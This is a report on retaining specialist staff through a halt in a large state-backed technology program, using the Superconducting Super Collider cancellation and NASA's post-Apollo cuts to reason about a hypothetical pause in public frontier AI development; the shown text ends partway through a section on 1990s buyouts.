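# Keeping researchers through a halt in a large state-backed technology program

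## What a halt is and why staff may leave

Large public technology programs, such as particle accelerators, space programs and weapons laboratories, depend on the knowledge of people who took years to learn their jobs. Much of this is tacit knowledge, or know-how that documents do not fully record. When a government stops such a program, its researchers and engineers may find other work, and restoring the funding later may not bring them back. A government that funded the development of frontier AI (the most capable AI systems of the day) and then temporarily halted it for safety reasons would face the same problem.

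Suppose a large state-backed technology program stops its main work for a year and must be able to restart at the end. Its buildings and computers will probably still be there, but it is much less clear which of its staff will remain.

### Kinds of halt

A halt is any stop in a program's main work, whether or not anyone intends to resume it. A cancellation is a halt that nobody intends to reverse, as when the US Congress ended the Superconducting Super Collider, a partly built particle accelerator in Texas, in 1993. A drawdown is a planned reduction of budget and staff over several years, such as NASA's around the end of the Apollo program. A funding gap is a temporary loss of money for continuing work, as when a laboratory's grant runs out before its renewal arrives. A pause is a halt meant to end once stated conditions are met.

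A long pause in frontier AI has no precedent, since the pauses that AI companies made in 2026 were short, so most of the evidence has to come from other kinds of halt that are only partly comparable. A cancellation shows where specialists go when they have no reason to wait, and probably overstates how many would leave a program that still paid them and expected to resume. In a drawdown, managers decide much of who goes, so the staff numbers mix dismissals with attrition, the share of staff who retire or leave by choice in a given period. Attrition is the figure that matters for a pause with guaranteed jobs. A funding gap seems closer to a pause because people expect the work to resume, but researchers in a funding gap are still allowed to work and can continue if they find another grant. In a state-backed pause, their funding could continue but the work would be forbidden, so another grant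 would not help.

One kind of halt can also become another. If nobody can meet the conditions for ending a pause, the pause becomes a cancellation without any announcement, and staff have to guess which one they are in.

### Who employs the staff

In this report, a state-backed program is one in which a government supplies so much of the money or the facilities that it can stop the main work. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses a broader definition. It counts any government-backed initiative with an explicit tie to national strategic interests and material public investment in domestic computing power, models or data. That includes subsidies to AI companies that would carry on without them, so the narrower definition is more useful for studying how a halt affects staff.

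Many of the people in a large state-backed program do not work for the government. The agency pays its civil servants from its own budget and usually has to follow formal rules to dismiss them. Other staff work for contractors. At most of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, for example, the government owns the laboratory, but a company or university runs it under contract and employs the staff. When a project stops, a contractor with other business can move people to it, which keeps them employed but takes them away from the program. University users do experiments at a program's facilities while a university pays their salaries, so they lose results long before a halt threatens their jobs.

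CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, depends heavily on visitors of this last sort. Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, attribute CERN's success partly to scientists coming for shorter or longer periods and then returning to their home institutions, research groups and companies. Visitors lose little by going home, so they would probably leave a halted program early, but a specialist can also wait out the halt in a university post without joining a competitor.

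### Proposals for a state-backed AI project

The best-known proposal in Europe is a "CERN for AI", which scientists there have been calling for for nearly ten years. Hoos and Irgens, who lead the board of Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, use the term for a single research center under a binding treaty, with purely public funding that lasts beyond ordinary political horizons. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* puts more emphasis on building Europe's own frontier models and giving talented people a reason to work there. The same think tank's *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) provides an institutional blueprint.

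Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) go much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that matches or outperforms people at most valuable work.) Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban all other training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. *Taking control* (2023) takes up the same design and adds that MAGIC would hire researchers from around the world and work to prevent illegal development by others.

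Other proposals are national. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that AI is too dangerous to leave in the hands of oligarchs. A state that followed this advice would inherit staff whom private employers had recruited, along with their pay expectations.

MAGIC is the most relevant proposal here because its design includes a pause. It would first build models on a par with existing ones and try to prove them safe. If it could not prove them safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence and breakthroughs before restarting. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say how MAGIC would pay or occupy its scientists during the wait, but they do propose non-compete clauses that would bar scientists who leave from joining similar AI projects.

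### What governments had set up by December 2026

No government had built anything like MAGIC. The closest thing to a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), was a few days old. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched it on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes a non-profit laboratory for open, long-term research and lists keeping AI talent in Europe among its purposes. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to add 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running around the clock.

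According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the states are preparing a consortium to pool their computing capacity. The consortium will be the shareholder of a non-profit European company that will recruit the researchers, who will presumably be company employees and not civil servants. Libnanews also reports that the private contribution mixes money with computing time and engineering support, and that the launch documents do not say how much cash the laboratory will get. This matters in a halt because donated computing time cannot pay salaries. The laboratory has no researchers to retain yet, as Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* expects operations to start in the second quarter of 2027.

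The European Union had also held a competition to train a large AI model. According to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), one project would receive up to 2.5% of the capacity of Europe's public supercomputers for one year, to train a model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Pala's *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (2026) reports that a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won. The award is public support for a private developer, and it ends after a year. Hoos and Irgens deny that the Commission's programs amount to a CERN for AI, though they were writing about its supercomputer and science-funding plans, not EFAI.

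The main federal effort in the United States is the Genesis Mission, which joins 15 federal agencies with industry, academia and the national laboratories to apply AI to science, according to The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026) calls it an "AI Manhattan Project" and reports that China launched its own system on 23 December 2025 to do scientific research through the national supercomputing network. On these descriptions, both programs are for using AI in science more than for racing to build the next general model. According to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, the force President Trump announced in the autumn of 2026 is a working group with 120 days to report on AI risks. It employs no researchers to train models.

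Britain has chosen smaller programs. The UK government presents its Sovereign AI unit as a kind of venture capital fund, and Global Government Forum's *UK government to launch AI research lab to support ‘bold, high-risk’ innovation* reports up to £40 million in public funding over six years for a new research laboratory. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission want mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. These proposals could one day lead to a reason to pause, but they do not create a joint project.

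The state-backed frontier program that might lose its staff in a pause is therefore still hypothetical, and what follows about it is inference.

### Which staff a training pause would idle

During a pause in frontier AI training, a developer trains no model above a stated level of capability or computing power until it has met stated conditions. In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) for everyone outside MAGIC. Such a limit leaves small experiments legal, so researchers could keep testing ideas at a modest scale and would lose only the large runs that show whether those ideas work.

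A halt would leave the least work for the researchers who design large training runs, the engineers who keep thousands of processors working together for weeks, and some of the people who prepare the data. Most of them do capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. People who operate existing models for users would notice little change. Safety staff, who work on alignment, security, monitoring and evaluation, might well be busier than before, because they would have to produce the evidence needed to end the halt. A broader order that also stopped staff from using the most capable models internally would affect any team that relied on those models for programming.

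A year's pause would idle only a minority of a laboratory's staff, but their skills are hard to replace, and a competitor that had not paused would be glad to hire them.

### The stay-or-leave condition

Whether one of these people stays depends on several things at once, and it helps to write them down together. The condition below is a simple accounting device for the present question. It is not an empirical result. A person stays when

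g + m + p·r ≥ o − c

where, in money or its equivalent over the period of the halt:

- g is pay during the halt
- m is what the interim work is worth to the person
- p is the person's own estimate of the chance that the program resumes
- r is the value to them of being there when it does
- o is the outside option, the best job they could take if they left
- c is the cost of moving, including any legal restriction on the new job

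Suppose, with invented figures, that the program keeps paying an engineer $400,000 a year during the halt and that she values the interim work at $50,000. Being present at the restart would be worth another $300,000 to her. A rival offers $650,000, and moving would cost her $60,000, so staying has to be worth at least $590,000. At the start of the halt, she thinks the chance of a restart is 80%. Staying is then worth $690,000 (400 + 50 + 0.8 × 300, in thousands), so she stays. Six months later, the conditions for restarting look no closer to being met, and she lowers her estimate to 40%. Her pay and the rival's offer have not changed, but staying is now worth only $570,000, so she leaves. She would leave at any estimate below about 47%.

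The program could have kept her by paying her another $20,000. If she had come to think a restart was only 10% likely, the extra pay needed would have been $110,000. Extra pay can substitute for a credible prospect of resuming, but the amount needed rises as a restart seems less likely, and the government has to pay it to everyone in her position.

One departure can also lead to another, because each experienced colleague who leaves makes a successful restart less likely and so lowers p for those who remain. Other things being equal, people with the best outside options will tend to leave first, and they may well be the people the program most needs. The program could therefore suffer a serious loss even if its average attrition rate is low.

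MAGIC shows how much a program's design sets these terms in advance. Hausenloy and colleagues expect it to attract talent through exclusive access to resources, cutting-edge research, reputation and funding. A halt would make the access and the research much less valuable to staff. But a worldwide ban on competing projects would remove the most tempting outside jobs, and the non-compete clauses would make the remaining ones harder to take. EFAI has no such protection. Hoos and Irgens observe that European scientists already work in practically all the American companies at the frontier, and those companies would be free to hire EFAI's staff as soon as it paused.

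The condition leaves out loyalty and the conviction that the pause is right, which people do not value in money, and job security, for which many would accept less. It also assumes that only those who stay can collect r. If the program promised to take leavers back at the restart, staff would gain less by waiting, so more would leave, but more might also return.

### Two separate losses

When staff leave, the program may lose the ability to restart, a rival may gain, or both. An engineer who retires or leaves to teach takes her tacit knowledge with her but gives nothing to a competitor. A researcher whose colleagues can do everything he does may not be needed for the restart, but could still take the program's best ideas to a rival.

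The losses probably also grow differently. A rival gains something from each person it hires, but the program's ability to restart depends on its core team, the smallest group whose knowledge it needs to begin again. A program might recover within months from losing a third of its staff if they were all outside the core team, but be unable to restart after losing a handful of core members.

Whether other developers have also stopped mainly affects how much rivals gain from hiring the staff who leave. In a unilateral pause, one developer stops alone, and its competitors can put its former staff to work on their next model immediately. In a coordinated pause, which also binds the main rivals, they can still hire these people but cannot use them for large training runs until the pause ends. Even then, the core team may break up, because finance and other industries also pay well for its skills.

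A remedy for one loss can therefore fail against the other. Garden leave, during which a departing employee is paid but may not work for a competitor, keeps fresh knowledge from a rival for some months, but the program still loses the engineer.

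## What happened to the Super Collider's staff after cancellation

The Superconducting Super Collider was a particle accelerator that the US Department of Energy was building around Waxahachie, about 30 miles south of Dallas. Two beams of protons would have traveled in opposite directions around an underground ring 54 miles long and collided at more than 20 times the energy of the Tevatron, the existing American accelerator at Fermilab, near Chicago. Physicists hoped to learn from the collisions where elementary particles get their mass. President Reagan endorsed the project in January 1987, at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. By the autumn of 1993 the estimate was nearly $11 billion, and the builders had spent about $2 billion and finished about a fifth of the work. Riordan (2016), in *A bridge too far*, counts the rising cost, the lack of foreign money and the end of the Cold War among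 the main reasons for the cancellation.

On 21 October 1993 a committee of both houses of Congress agreed to end the project. Senator J. Bennett Johnston, its leading supporter in Congress, said it "cannot be revived", the American Institute of Physics reported in *It's Over* (1993). Congress still gave the project $640 million for the year, the amount the administration had requested for construction, but only to close it down. The staff therefore never had to guess whether the project was paused or cancelled.

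### Who worked at the laboratory

Some 2,000 people worked at the site or in the project's Dallas offices, according to AIP's *Congress Cancels SSC and Allocates High Budgets for Technology in 1994* (1993). About 200 of them were physicists, most of whom had moved to Texas from Energy Department laboratories or from universities and laboratories in the United States and Europe. *Federal Research* (1994), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, lists 2,595 people as eligible for severance pay. That figure includes 415 employees of three companies that made magnets for the collider. Without them the total is 2,180, close to AIP's figure.

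Hardly any of these people were civil servants. Universities Research Association (URA), the consortium that ran the laboratory under contract, employed 1,241 of them, and other contractors on the site employed 939. The Department of Energy's *FY 1995 Congressional Budget Request* lists the equivalent of 82 full-time federal posts for the project in fiscal 1993, and 70 to oversee the closure in each of the next two years. The government kept most of its posts, though perhaps with different people in them, while nearly all the contractors' staff lost their jobs.

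The physicists on staff were less senior than the project's prestige would suggest. Riordan writes that many of the collider's designers returned to tenured posts after 1988. Maury Tigner, who had led the design group, went back to Cornell University. Younger physicists without tenure did move to Texas, as did the design group's second-tier managers. Many of the engineers came from defense companies that were shrinking as the Cold War ended. A large part of the staff therefore had no secure job to return to.

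The Super Collider's staff had worked under the threat of cancellation for some time. The House of Representatives voted to end the project in June 1992, but the Senate rescued it. The House voted against it again in 1993, by 280 to 150, according to The Scientist. Hoke reported in *Erosion Of Congressional Support For Supercollider Frustrates, Angers Nation's High-Energy Physicists* that the yearly fight over money was disrupting work at the laboratory. Even so, about 200 physicists were still there when the project was cancelled.

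### From the vote to the last departure

The laboratory's director, Roy Schwitters, resigned on 5 November 1993, about two weeks after the committee's decision. According to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994), he told friends that he was uncomfortable and inexperienced as a "funeral director". URA gave the job of closing the laboratory to John Peoples, who also remained director of Fermilab.

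On 17 November the Energy Department formally notified URA that the project was over. Between Thanksgiving and Christmas the laboratory sent termination notices to nearly 2,000 scientists and other staff, so almost everyone knew within about two months of the decision that their job would end. By February 1994 the project had also terminated all but two of the 1,278 subcontracts it considered for termination. It kept those two only because finishing the work was cheaper than stopping it.

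Closing the laboratory gave some physicists work for more than a year. Thomas Kirk had led the design and construction of one of the two large detectors that would have recorded the collisions. He served as deputy director for the closure, according to the American Physical Society (APS). George Yost, a former leader of the other detector project, helped manage the laboratory's library until his employment ended in April 1995.

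Meanwhile, Texas and the Energy Department looked for another use for the site. In the autumn of 1994, a year after the cancellation, the department reviewed nine proposals, including one for a center for superconductor and low-temperature technology, but it had no money to fund any of them. A separate plan for a cancer treatment center lasted until late May 1995, when the Texas legislature refused to pay its operating costs.

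Fred Gilman, the last of the laboratory's 190 PhD physicists still employed as a physicist by URA, left in mid-June 1995, according to Physics Today's *Waxahachie Site Finds No Takers as SSC Physicists Move On* (1995). John McGill, an accelerator physicist by training, was still there after him, but his job was mostly to collect and shut down the computers.

The physicists' departure took about 20 months in all. The laboratory had dismissed nearly all of them, and those who stayed into 1995 did so because the closure still needed them or because they had not found another job, so the 20 months don't measure how long they were willing to wait. Physics Today gives figures only for the start and end of the period, so it is impossible to tell from its reports how fast people left or how many went before they had to.

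### What the severance money paid for

The law that ended the project allowed the contractors' full-time employees severance of up to 90 days' pay, counted from the date of their termination notice, plus reasonable relocation expenses and assistance (AIP, *Congressional Language Terminating the SSC*, 1993). For someone who received notice in early December, the 90 days would have ended in early March.

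In late November, the Energy Department announced its own terms: 60 days' pay, a $15,000 "dislocation allowance", and continued life and health insurance. For most people, this was probably worth more than 90 days' pay alone. On a hypothetical salary of $60,000, 90 days' pay comes to about $14,800, while 60 days' pay plus the allowance comes to about $24,900. But Congress had also allowed relocation costs on top of the 90 days' pay, and the flat allowance seems to have replaced them. If so, someone with an expensive move could have been worse off.

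The department expected the severance packages to cost $78 million, or about $30,000 a person, out of an estimated $568 million for the whole closure. It expected to spend $173 million on settling with subcontractors. These are March 1994 estimates, and the final amounts may have differed. However, GAO considered the severance figure firm because the department had by then fixed the terms and the number of people who qualified.

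All this money made leaving easier. The allowance reduced c, the cost of moving in the stay-or-leave condition. Staff received the money because their jobs had ended, and GAO lists no requirement that they remain available or return if the project revived. A retention payment is meant to keep people, so it goes only to those who stay until a stated date. The packages may have kept a few people for some weeks, because anyone who resigned before the notices went out risked getting nothing. But they gave nobody a reason to stay in Texas after that.

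### The warning of January 1994

One group, a National Research Council panel, argued for paying people to stay. Texas had asked the council, which advises the government on science, how the state might use what was left of the project. The panel, led by National Academy of Engineering president Robert M. White, replied in January 1994. AIP's *National Research Council Panel Makes Recommendations Regarding SSC* (1994) quotes the panel as calling the staff "the most rapidly wasting asset". Some of the best were already leaving for other jobs.

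The panel proposed keeping about 100 scientists and engineers, mainly those who knew most about the magnets and computers, along with supporting staff. This would have cost $20 million to $30 million a year, or 3% to 5% of what Congress had set aside for the closure. The group would have maintained the equipment and looked for other uses for it. The panel warned that Texas and the federal government would have far fewer ways to use the facilities without these people, and that only a few months remained to keep them.

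The panel's figure of 100 people, about 5% of the staff, is the closest thing in the Super Collider's history to an estimate of a core team. It is rough, because the panel had spent one full day touring the site and hearing presentations, and White cautioned that it had little time and hardly any information about costs. The 100 people were also meant to find new uses for the magnets and computers. A team able to resume building the collider might have needed to be much larger.

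Lack of money was probably not the main obstacle. GAO calculated in April 1994 that the department had $735 million available for the closure, $167 million more than it expected to need. The difference would have paid for the panel's group for at least five years. But the law restricted the money to an orderly closure. GAO believed the department could use it to collect and evaluate proposals for the site, but not to pay for new uses. The panel's group would have spent much of its time developing such proposals, so the department might have been able to pay for at least part of the group's work. In March the department gave Texas $6 million to develop ideas.

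The search for a new use was too slow to help. The panel had spoken of a few months, but the department did not review the nine proposals until about nine months later. By the summer of 1995, the site had no new use and no group of physicists to run one.

### Where the physicists went

Fermilab was the obvious destination. URA ran both laboratories, Peoples directed both, and Fermilab expected 120 people to retire or leave within months. Yet Peoples said that he would hire only 18 of the Super Collider's 150 high-energy physicists, or 12%. (The figure of 150 is lower than the 190 or 200 in the other reports, presumably because some of the laboratory's physicists had other specialties.)

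Riordan's comparison with Fermilab suggests why the location mattered. He argues that Fermilab's existing staff of skilled accelerator builders could have turned to other productive work whenever Congress cut the collider's funding. The Texas laboratory was new and existed only for the collider, so its staff had no other research to do there when Congress stopped the project.

Others found university posts or went to laboratories at Stanford and CERN, according to the Dallas Observer's *How Texas Came Within an Atom’s Breadth of Discovering the God Particle*, and some left physics. The best-known estimate, published in *Science* on 28 October 1994, is that about half of the physicists had found work outside the field. Physics Today repeats the estimate without explaining how *Science* arrived at it, so it is unclear whether it came from a survey, the laboratory's records or a few people's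 impressions.

The estimate also dates from October 1994, when some physicists were still working on the closure, so it may cover all of the laboratory's physicists or only those who had already left. Some who were outside physics then may have returned later. No later study seems to have followed these careers statistically. "About half" is therefore a reasonable guess at the loss after one year, but not a measured rate.

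The careers that Physics Today describes show how much the outcome depended on seniority and luck. Gilman, the laboratory's former deputy director, went to a named chair at Carnegie Mellon University. Yost had also held a senior position but had no permanent post to go to when his job ended. He taught himself the programming language Visual Basic and hoped to support himself with contract work until he found a job in physics. McGill still saw a few chances to do accelerator research, and some employers had called him because he knew about computer networks.

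Jim Dunlea, who had received his doctorate in 1987 and worked on one of the detectors, went into finance. After the cancellation he saw little future in high-energy physics, but he had trouble making employers understand what he could do. He eventually joined a consulting firm whose president had been a physicist, and by February 1994, less than four months after the vote, he was working through it at Fidelity Investments in Boston. Even a successful search for a new use of the site would have come too late to keep him.

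Some of the foreign staff could hardly go home. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Working on SSC Face a Dim Future* (1993) describes about two dozen Russian physicists who had moved to Waxahachie when the Russian economy could no longer support much science. One of their colleagues, the Lithuanian physicist Guenakh Mitselmakher, had given up a well-paid job in Europe two years earlier and brought his family to Texas. People in this position would probably have accepted an offer of modest pay to wait for a restart.

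### Physicists who stayed at their universities

Many of the physicists who worked on the collider remained employees of a university or a national laboratory and were never on the collider laboratory's payroll. Most of them kept their jobs.

According to Hsu's *Supercollider's Cancellation Changes Physicists' Lives*, Harvard had lost about half a million dollars in funding by about four months after the vote. Most of its professors had other projects to turn to, but the university had to lay off two engineers. At nearby Tufts, the physicist W. Anthony Mann had worked full-time on the collider, and his group had been two and a half weeks from mass-producing detector parts. He kept his position and planned to study neutrinos and the decay of the components of atomic nuclei, partly to avoid constant travel to Europe.

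Ryszard Stroynowski kept his post and his line of research after the cancellation. He had left the California Institute of Technology in 1991 to lead the high-energy physics group at Southern Methodist University in Dallas, where he worked on a very large magnet for the Super Collider. He later led the design and construction of a major component of ATLAS, one of the detectors at the European laboratory CERN that found the Higgs boson. The Super Collider's builders had hoped to discover that particle.

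A university job did not protect everyone. Dunlea was a research associate at the University of Rochester, but the collider project funded his salary, so his job depended on the project almost as much as a laboratory employee's did. Malcolm Duncan, an associate professor at the University of Iowa, did not depend on the laboratory's payroll, but he decided in 1993 to become a lawyer, as Houghteling recounts in *Malcolm Duncan and the New Laws of Physics*. Secure pay and other research that a person still wanted to do seem to have mattered most.

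### How a pause would differ

The Super Collider's staff had no promise that work would resume. From the day of the cancellation decision, the chance of a restart (p in the stay-or-leave condition) was close to zero, and their pay (g) was about to stop.

The Super Collider's staff also had no direct rival trying to hire them at higher pay. CERN was planning the only comparable machine, the Large Hadron Collider, but the project did not get final approval until 1996, according to Riordan. George Brandenburg, who directed Harvard's high-energy physics laboratory, told Hsu that the Europeans had already divided up much of the work, leaving limited room for Americans. In this respect, the Super Collider's experience likely understates the risk that an AI program pausing alone would lose its researchers to rivals.

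The job market for physicists was weak. Hsu reports that many new PhDs were taking jobs on Wall Street because they could not find research jobs. A weak market gives staff a reason to keep whatever job they have, but it also pushes those who must leave into other professions, where their knowledge of accelerators goes out of date. AI researchers who left a paused program would probably go sooner but stay closer to their old work, and the program might be able to hire them back if it could match their new pay.

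## How NASA's workforce shrank after Apollo

NASA kept flying missions while it shrank, so each round of cuts meant choosing who would stay. The Super Collider laboratory faced few such choices because almost everyone there lost their job. Many of NASA's youngest engineers quit before anyone dismissed them.

The decline began before the first Moon landing in July 1969. According to *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities, NASA's appropriations exceeded $5 billion a year in the mid-1960s and had fallen to $3.3 billion by the year after the landing. In 1970 NASA dropped three planned missions, and Apollo 17 ended the program in late 1972.

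NASA's civil service workforce fell by about 42%, from about 35,900 in 1967 to about 21,000 in 1980, according to GAO's *NASA Personnel* (1996). *NASA Engineers and the Age of Apollo*, a history that draws on interviews with the engineers, estimates that contractors' employees outnumbered civil servants by ten to one in 1966 and by about two to one in the 1980s. These ratios imply that contractor staff fell by almost nine-tenths, from roughly 360,000 to little more than 40,000. The contractor numbers are rough, but the difference between the two declines is too large for errors in the estimates to explain.

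### Kennedy Space Center

On 30 April 1969 Kurt Debus, the director of Kennedy Space Center in Florida, told local leaders that a smaller budget would slow Apollo from five launches a year to three and cut the center's workforce by about 20%, from 23,500 to 18,500, by the end of June 1970. He hoped much of the cut would come through attrition. Turnover averaged 14% a year at the contractors responsible for the rocket stages and reached 25% at some support contractors, and he thought more people would see the first Moon landing as a natural time to leave.

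Debus needed 5,000 people to leave, and the plan left little margin. If the total of 23,500 included the center's 2,920 civil servants, the contractors had about 20,600 people. At those rates, between 2,900 and 5,100 of them would have left within a year if the companies hired no replacements.

*Moonport* reports that by mid-1970 the workforce had fallen by nearly 7,300, to 16,235. The number of civil servants had fallen by only 40, to 2,880, so the contractors had lost more than a third of their staff. They lost at least 2,000 more people than ordinary attrition would have removed in a year. They must have dismissed these people or moved them elsewhere, unless staff were also resigning faster than usual. The number working on Apollo launches fell by half from its 1968 peak of 17,000.

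NASA had planned for contractors to absorb such losses, and had contracted out much of Apollo partly to avoid having too many civil servants when the program ended. But the number of civil servants eventually fell too. At Kennedy it was down to 2,425 by the end of Apollo, 17% below the 1969 figure.

The people who stayed had less to do, as the time between launches stretched to eight months. Managers tried to keep everyone busy and encouraged astronauts to visit the launch teams. *Moonport* concludes that morale never became a significant problem, although the astronaut Alan Shepard compared the mood to how the Wright brothers would have felt if they had been refused money for a second plane.

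### Losses at other contractors

In April 1968, more than a year before the first Moon landing, the NZPA-Reuter press report *American Space Programme Diminishes* described large cuts at companies that built rockets and engines. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, gives figures for the contractors that worked there alongside civil servants.

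| Staff | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocketdyne (rocket engines) | 20,000 in 1964 | 11,500 in 1968 | −43% |
| Aerojet-General (rocket engines) | 34,000 in 1963 | 18,400 in 1968 | −46% |
| Michoud rocket assembly plant, New Orleans | 13,000 in 1966 | 7,000 in 1968 | −46% |
| Main contractors in Huntsville | 9,785 in 1965 | 920 in 1974 | −91% |
| Marshall's civil servants | 7,086 in late 1967 | 4,564 in 1974 | −36% |

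Not all of this decline was due to Apollo. Aerojet's began in 1963, when NASA was still expanding, so the company must have been losing other work too. The 1974 figure for Marshall is its staff limit, so the actual number may have been slightly lower.

### Who the layoff rules selected

Contractors could choose whom to dismiss, subject to their own policies and union agreements. NASA had to follow the civil service rules for a layoff, which the government calls a reduction in force. In outline, the rules worked like this:

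1. Managers decided which positions to abolish and grouped together jobs similar enough for their holders to be interchangeable. Employees competed to stay only with others in the same group.
2. The personnel office ranked the people in each group. Permanent staff came before those with less secure appointments. Among people with the same status, military veterans came before non-veterans, and only then did length of service count.
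3. The people at the bottom of the list lost their positions first.
4. Someone who lost a position could often displace a lower-ranking colleague from another job that he was qualified to do, sometimes at a lower grade. That colleague might then displace somebody else.

A veteran hired in 1963 could therefore outrank a non-veteran hired in 1955. How much the program needed either of them hardly mattered.

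Marshall was the first large NASA center to face job cuts. On 9 November 1967, the day of the first Saturn V launch, its director, Wernher von Braun, learned that he had to cut 700 positions. He hoped that attrition would reduce the number of layoffs to 640. The personnel office expected that, as a result, another 1,300 people would change jobs within the center, about two for every person dismissed.

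Few of these dismissals took place. A union sued, arguing that NASA could not lay off civil servants while contractors did the same work, and a court halted the layoff two days before it was due. After a settlement and further departures, Marshall terminated only 57 people. Yet by May 1968 it had lost 787 employees, many through retirement or transfer, which was more than the original plan required.

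No scientist or engineer was forced to leave, but they left at more than twice the usual rate. Of the 145 who left during the four months of the layoff, 113 were under 40. Younger staff had reason to go because new employees would be dismissed first and everyone expected another round of layoffs. They probably also found it easier to move. This fits the stay-or-leave condition, which predicts that people with good outside options will leave early, although their ages don't show how good they were at their jobs.

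Marshall later estimated that it had missed its intended mix of skills by 47%. Management had planned around the positions it wanted to keep, but the court case and voluntary departures largely determined who remained. Hiring could not correct the mix, since the center replaced only one in 14 of the people who left that fiscal year.

Five more layoffs took place by 1974. By the fourth, in June 1972, the average age of Marshall's employees had risen by three years. The lack of recruits probably contributed at least as much to this increase as the departure of younger employees. More than four years had passed since the first layoff, so the average age would have risen by more than four years if nobody had joined or left.

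The rules also removed some of the most experienced people. The 1970 layoff affected a dozen of the German engineers who had come to the United States with von Braun after the Second World War, and seven lost their jobs. They had no American military service to protect them, and six had never converted to ordinary civil service status. Others took demotions, including Walter Jacobi, who went from branch chief to designer.

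Managers found some ways around the rules. In 1970 Marshall divided its jobs into more categories, which let managers pick individuals for dismissal without having to favor more senior colleagues or veterans. In 1971 it saved 42 experienced technical staff by promising to make the same reductions through attrition. Some NASA centers also dismissed more people than necessary to make room for young recruits, but the next round of cuts eliminated the vacancies.

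### Where the engineers went

Contractors worked hard to relocate Kennedy's Apollo staff, and many found jobs in other parts of the country. Local unemployment never exceeded 6.5%, but that figure is weak evidence that engineers found comparable work, because it excluded people who had moved away. Huntsville fared worse, losing 11,000 space and defense jobs in four years, and fewer of the people dismissed in 1970 than in 1968 could find new work nearby.

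Aerojet moved about 50 propellant chemists to water purification, according to NZPA-Reuter. Some highly specialized physicists had to choose between taking a large pay cut and leaving the company, losing their seniority and benefits. Military space programs were still growing slowly and presumably took on some of the others. But a Boeing manager at Michoud said that an engineer could no longer just cross the road to a competitor when his company lost a contract.

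NASA also tried to keep some people by paying several companies for "paper studies", research jobs meant to occupy talented staff until new projects arrived. Engineers at Northrop complained that they had little else to do. The marketing director of Hughes Aircraft asked, "How long can a man hold his breath?" These engineers still had their pay, but they saw little value in the work and didn't know when the next project would start.

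None of these accounts includes a figure for how many engineers left aerospace for good. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency studied the re-employment of laid-off defense workers in the 1960s, too early to cover people who lost their jobs after the first Moon landing.

### What survived into Skylab and the Shuttle

NASA still had enough skilled people to carry out difficult projects. Marshall led the work on Skylab, the space station that astronauts occupied in 1973 and 1974, and later developed major parts of the Shuttle. It also moved into space telescopes. In 1968 the center had set up an office to find new projects that could use its existing skills. William Lucas, who ran the office and later became Marshall's director, believed the center would have closed without this diversification. NASA considered closing Marshall in 1975 and again under President Carter. It decided against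 closure the first time partly because the Shuttle program would have suffered.

Marshall lost most of its ability to build hardware itself. Under what its staff called the arsenal system, the center's engineers had designed, made and tested hardware in their own workshops, which helped them judge contractors' work. In 1974 Rocco Petrone, then director, announced that the center had eliminated its capacity to manufacture and check major hardware. James Kingsbury, one of the managers who planned the reorganization, thought the change made the engineers less complacent and more self-reliant, but Lucas thought it had weakened the center.

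Many of the engineers interviewed for *NASA Engineers and the Age of Apollo* agreed with Lucas and complained that they had become "contract monitors" who supervised other people's engineering. Some doubted that anyone could do this well without hands-on experience. Their accounts are firsthand evidence about tacit knowledge, but they are also memories of a favorite period. The shift to contractors had also begun before the cuts. Sam Browning, a propulsion engineer at Marshall, recalled that the center was already doing little of its own work by the mid-1960s.

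Skylab and the Shuttle show that NASA's remaining staff could take on new projects, but NASA never tested whether it could restart Apollo. It did not try to resume production of the Saturn V, the rocket that had carried astronauts to the Moon, and its next lunar landing, planned for 2028, depends on different rockets and landers.

### Did NASA lose a generation of talent?

*Protecting the space workforce*, an opinion article in The Space Review, claims that the layoffs of the 1970s "threw away a generation's worth of highly qualified men and women". It says that many of them refused to return when the industry needed them in the 1980s, and cites the Challenger accident and the Hubble telescope's defective mirror as signs of an inexperienced workforce.

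The size of the cuts makes a large loss plausible, but the article has no figures for how many people left the field or declined to return. It acknowledges that the stories of rocket engineers with doctorates driving taxis may be apocryphal, and it does not trace either failure to a shortage of experienced staff. *Power to Explore* argues more cautiously that the years of cuts changed Marshall in ways that contributed to NASA's problems in the 1980s. The loss of workshops and of independent technical judgment could have had this effect even if every dismissed engineer had found good work elsewhere in aerospace.

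The evidence for a gap in the age structure is better. At Marshall, young engineers left, the center replaced few of them, and those who remained grew older together. Joseph Totten, a Marshall engineer, later said that almost all of the center's own staff were old enough to retire. So NASA probably missed much of a generation of recruits. Whether the country lost a generation of aerospace talent is unknown, since engineers who moved from Apollo to military programs kept using most of their skills.

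### Paying people to leave

NASA cut its staff again in the 1990s, this time starting with buyouts. A 1994 law allowed federal agencies to pay employees up to $25,000 each to leave. NASA had planned to offer no more than 825 buyouts, but nearly 2,000 people expressed interest, so it raised the number to 1,252. In 1995 it opened a second round to all employees.

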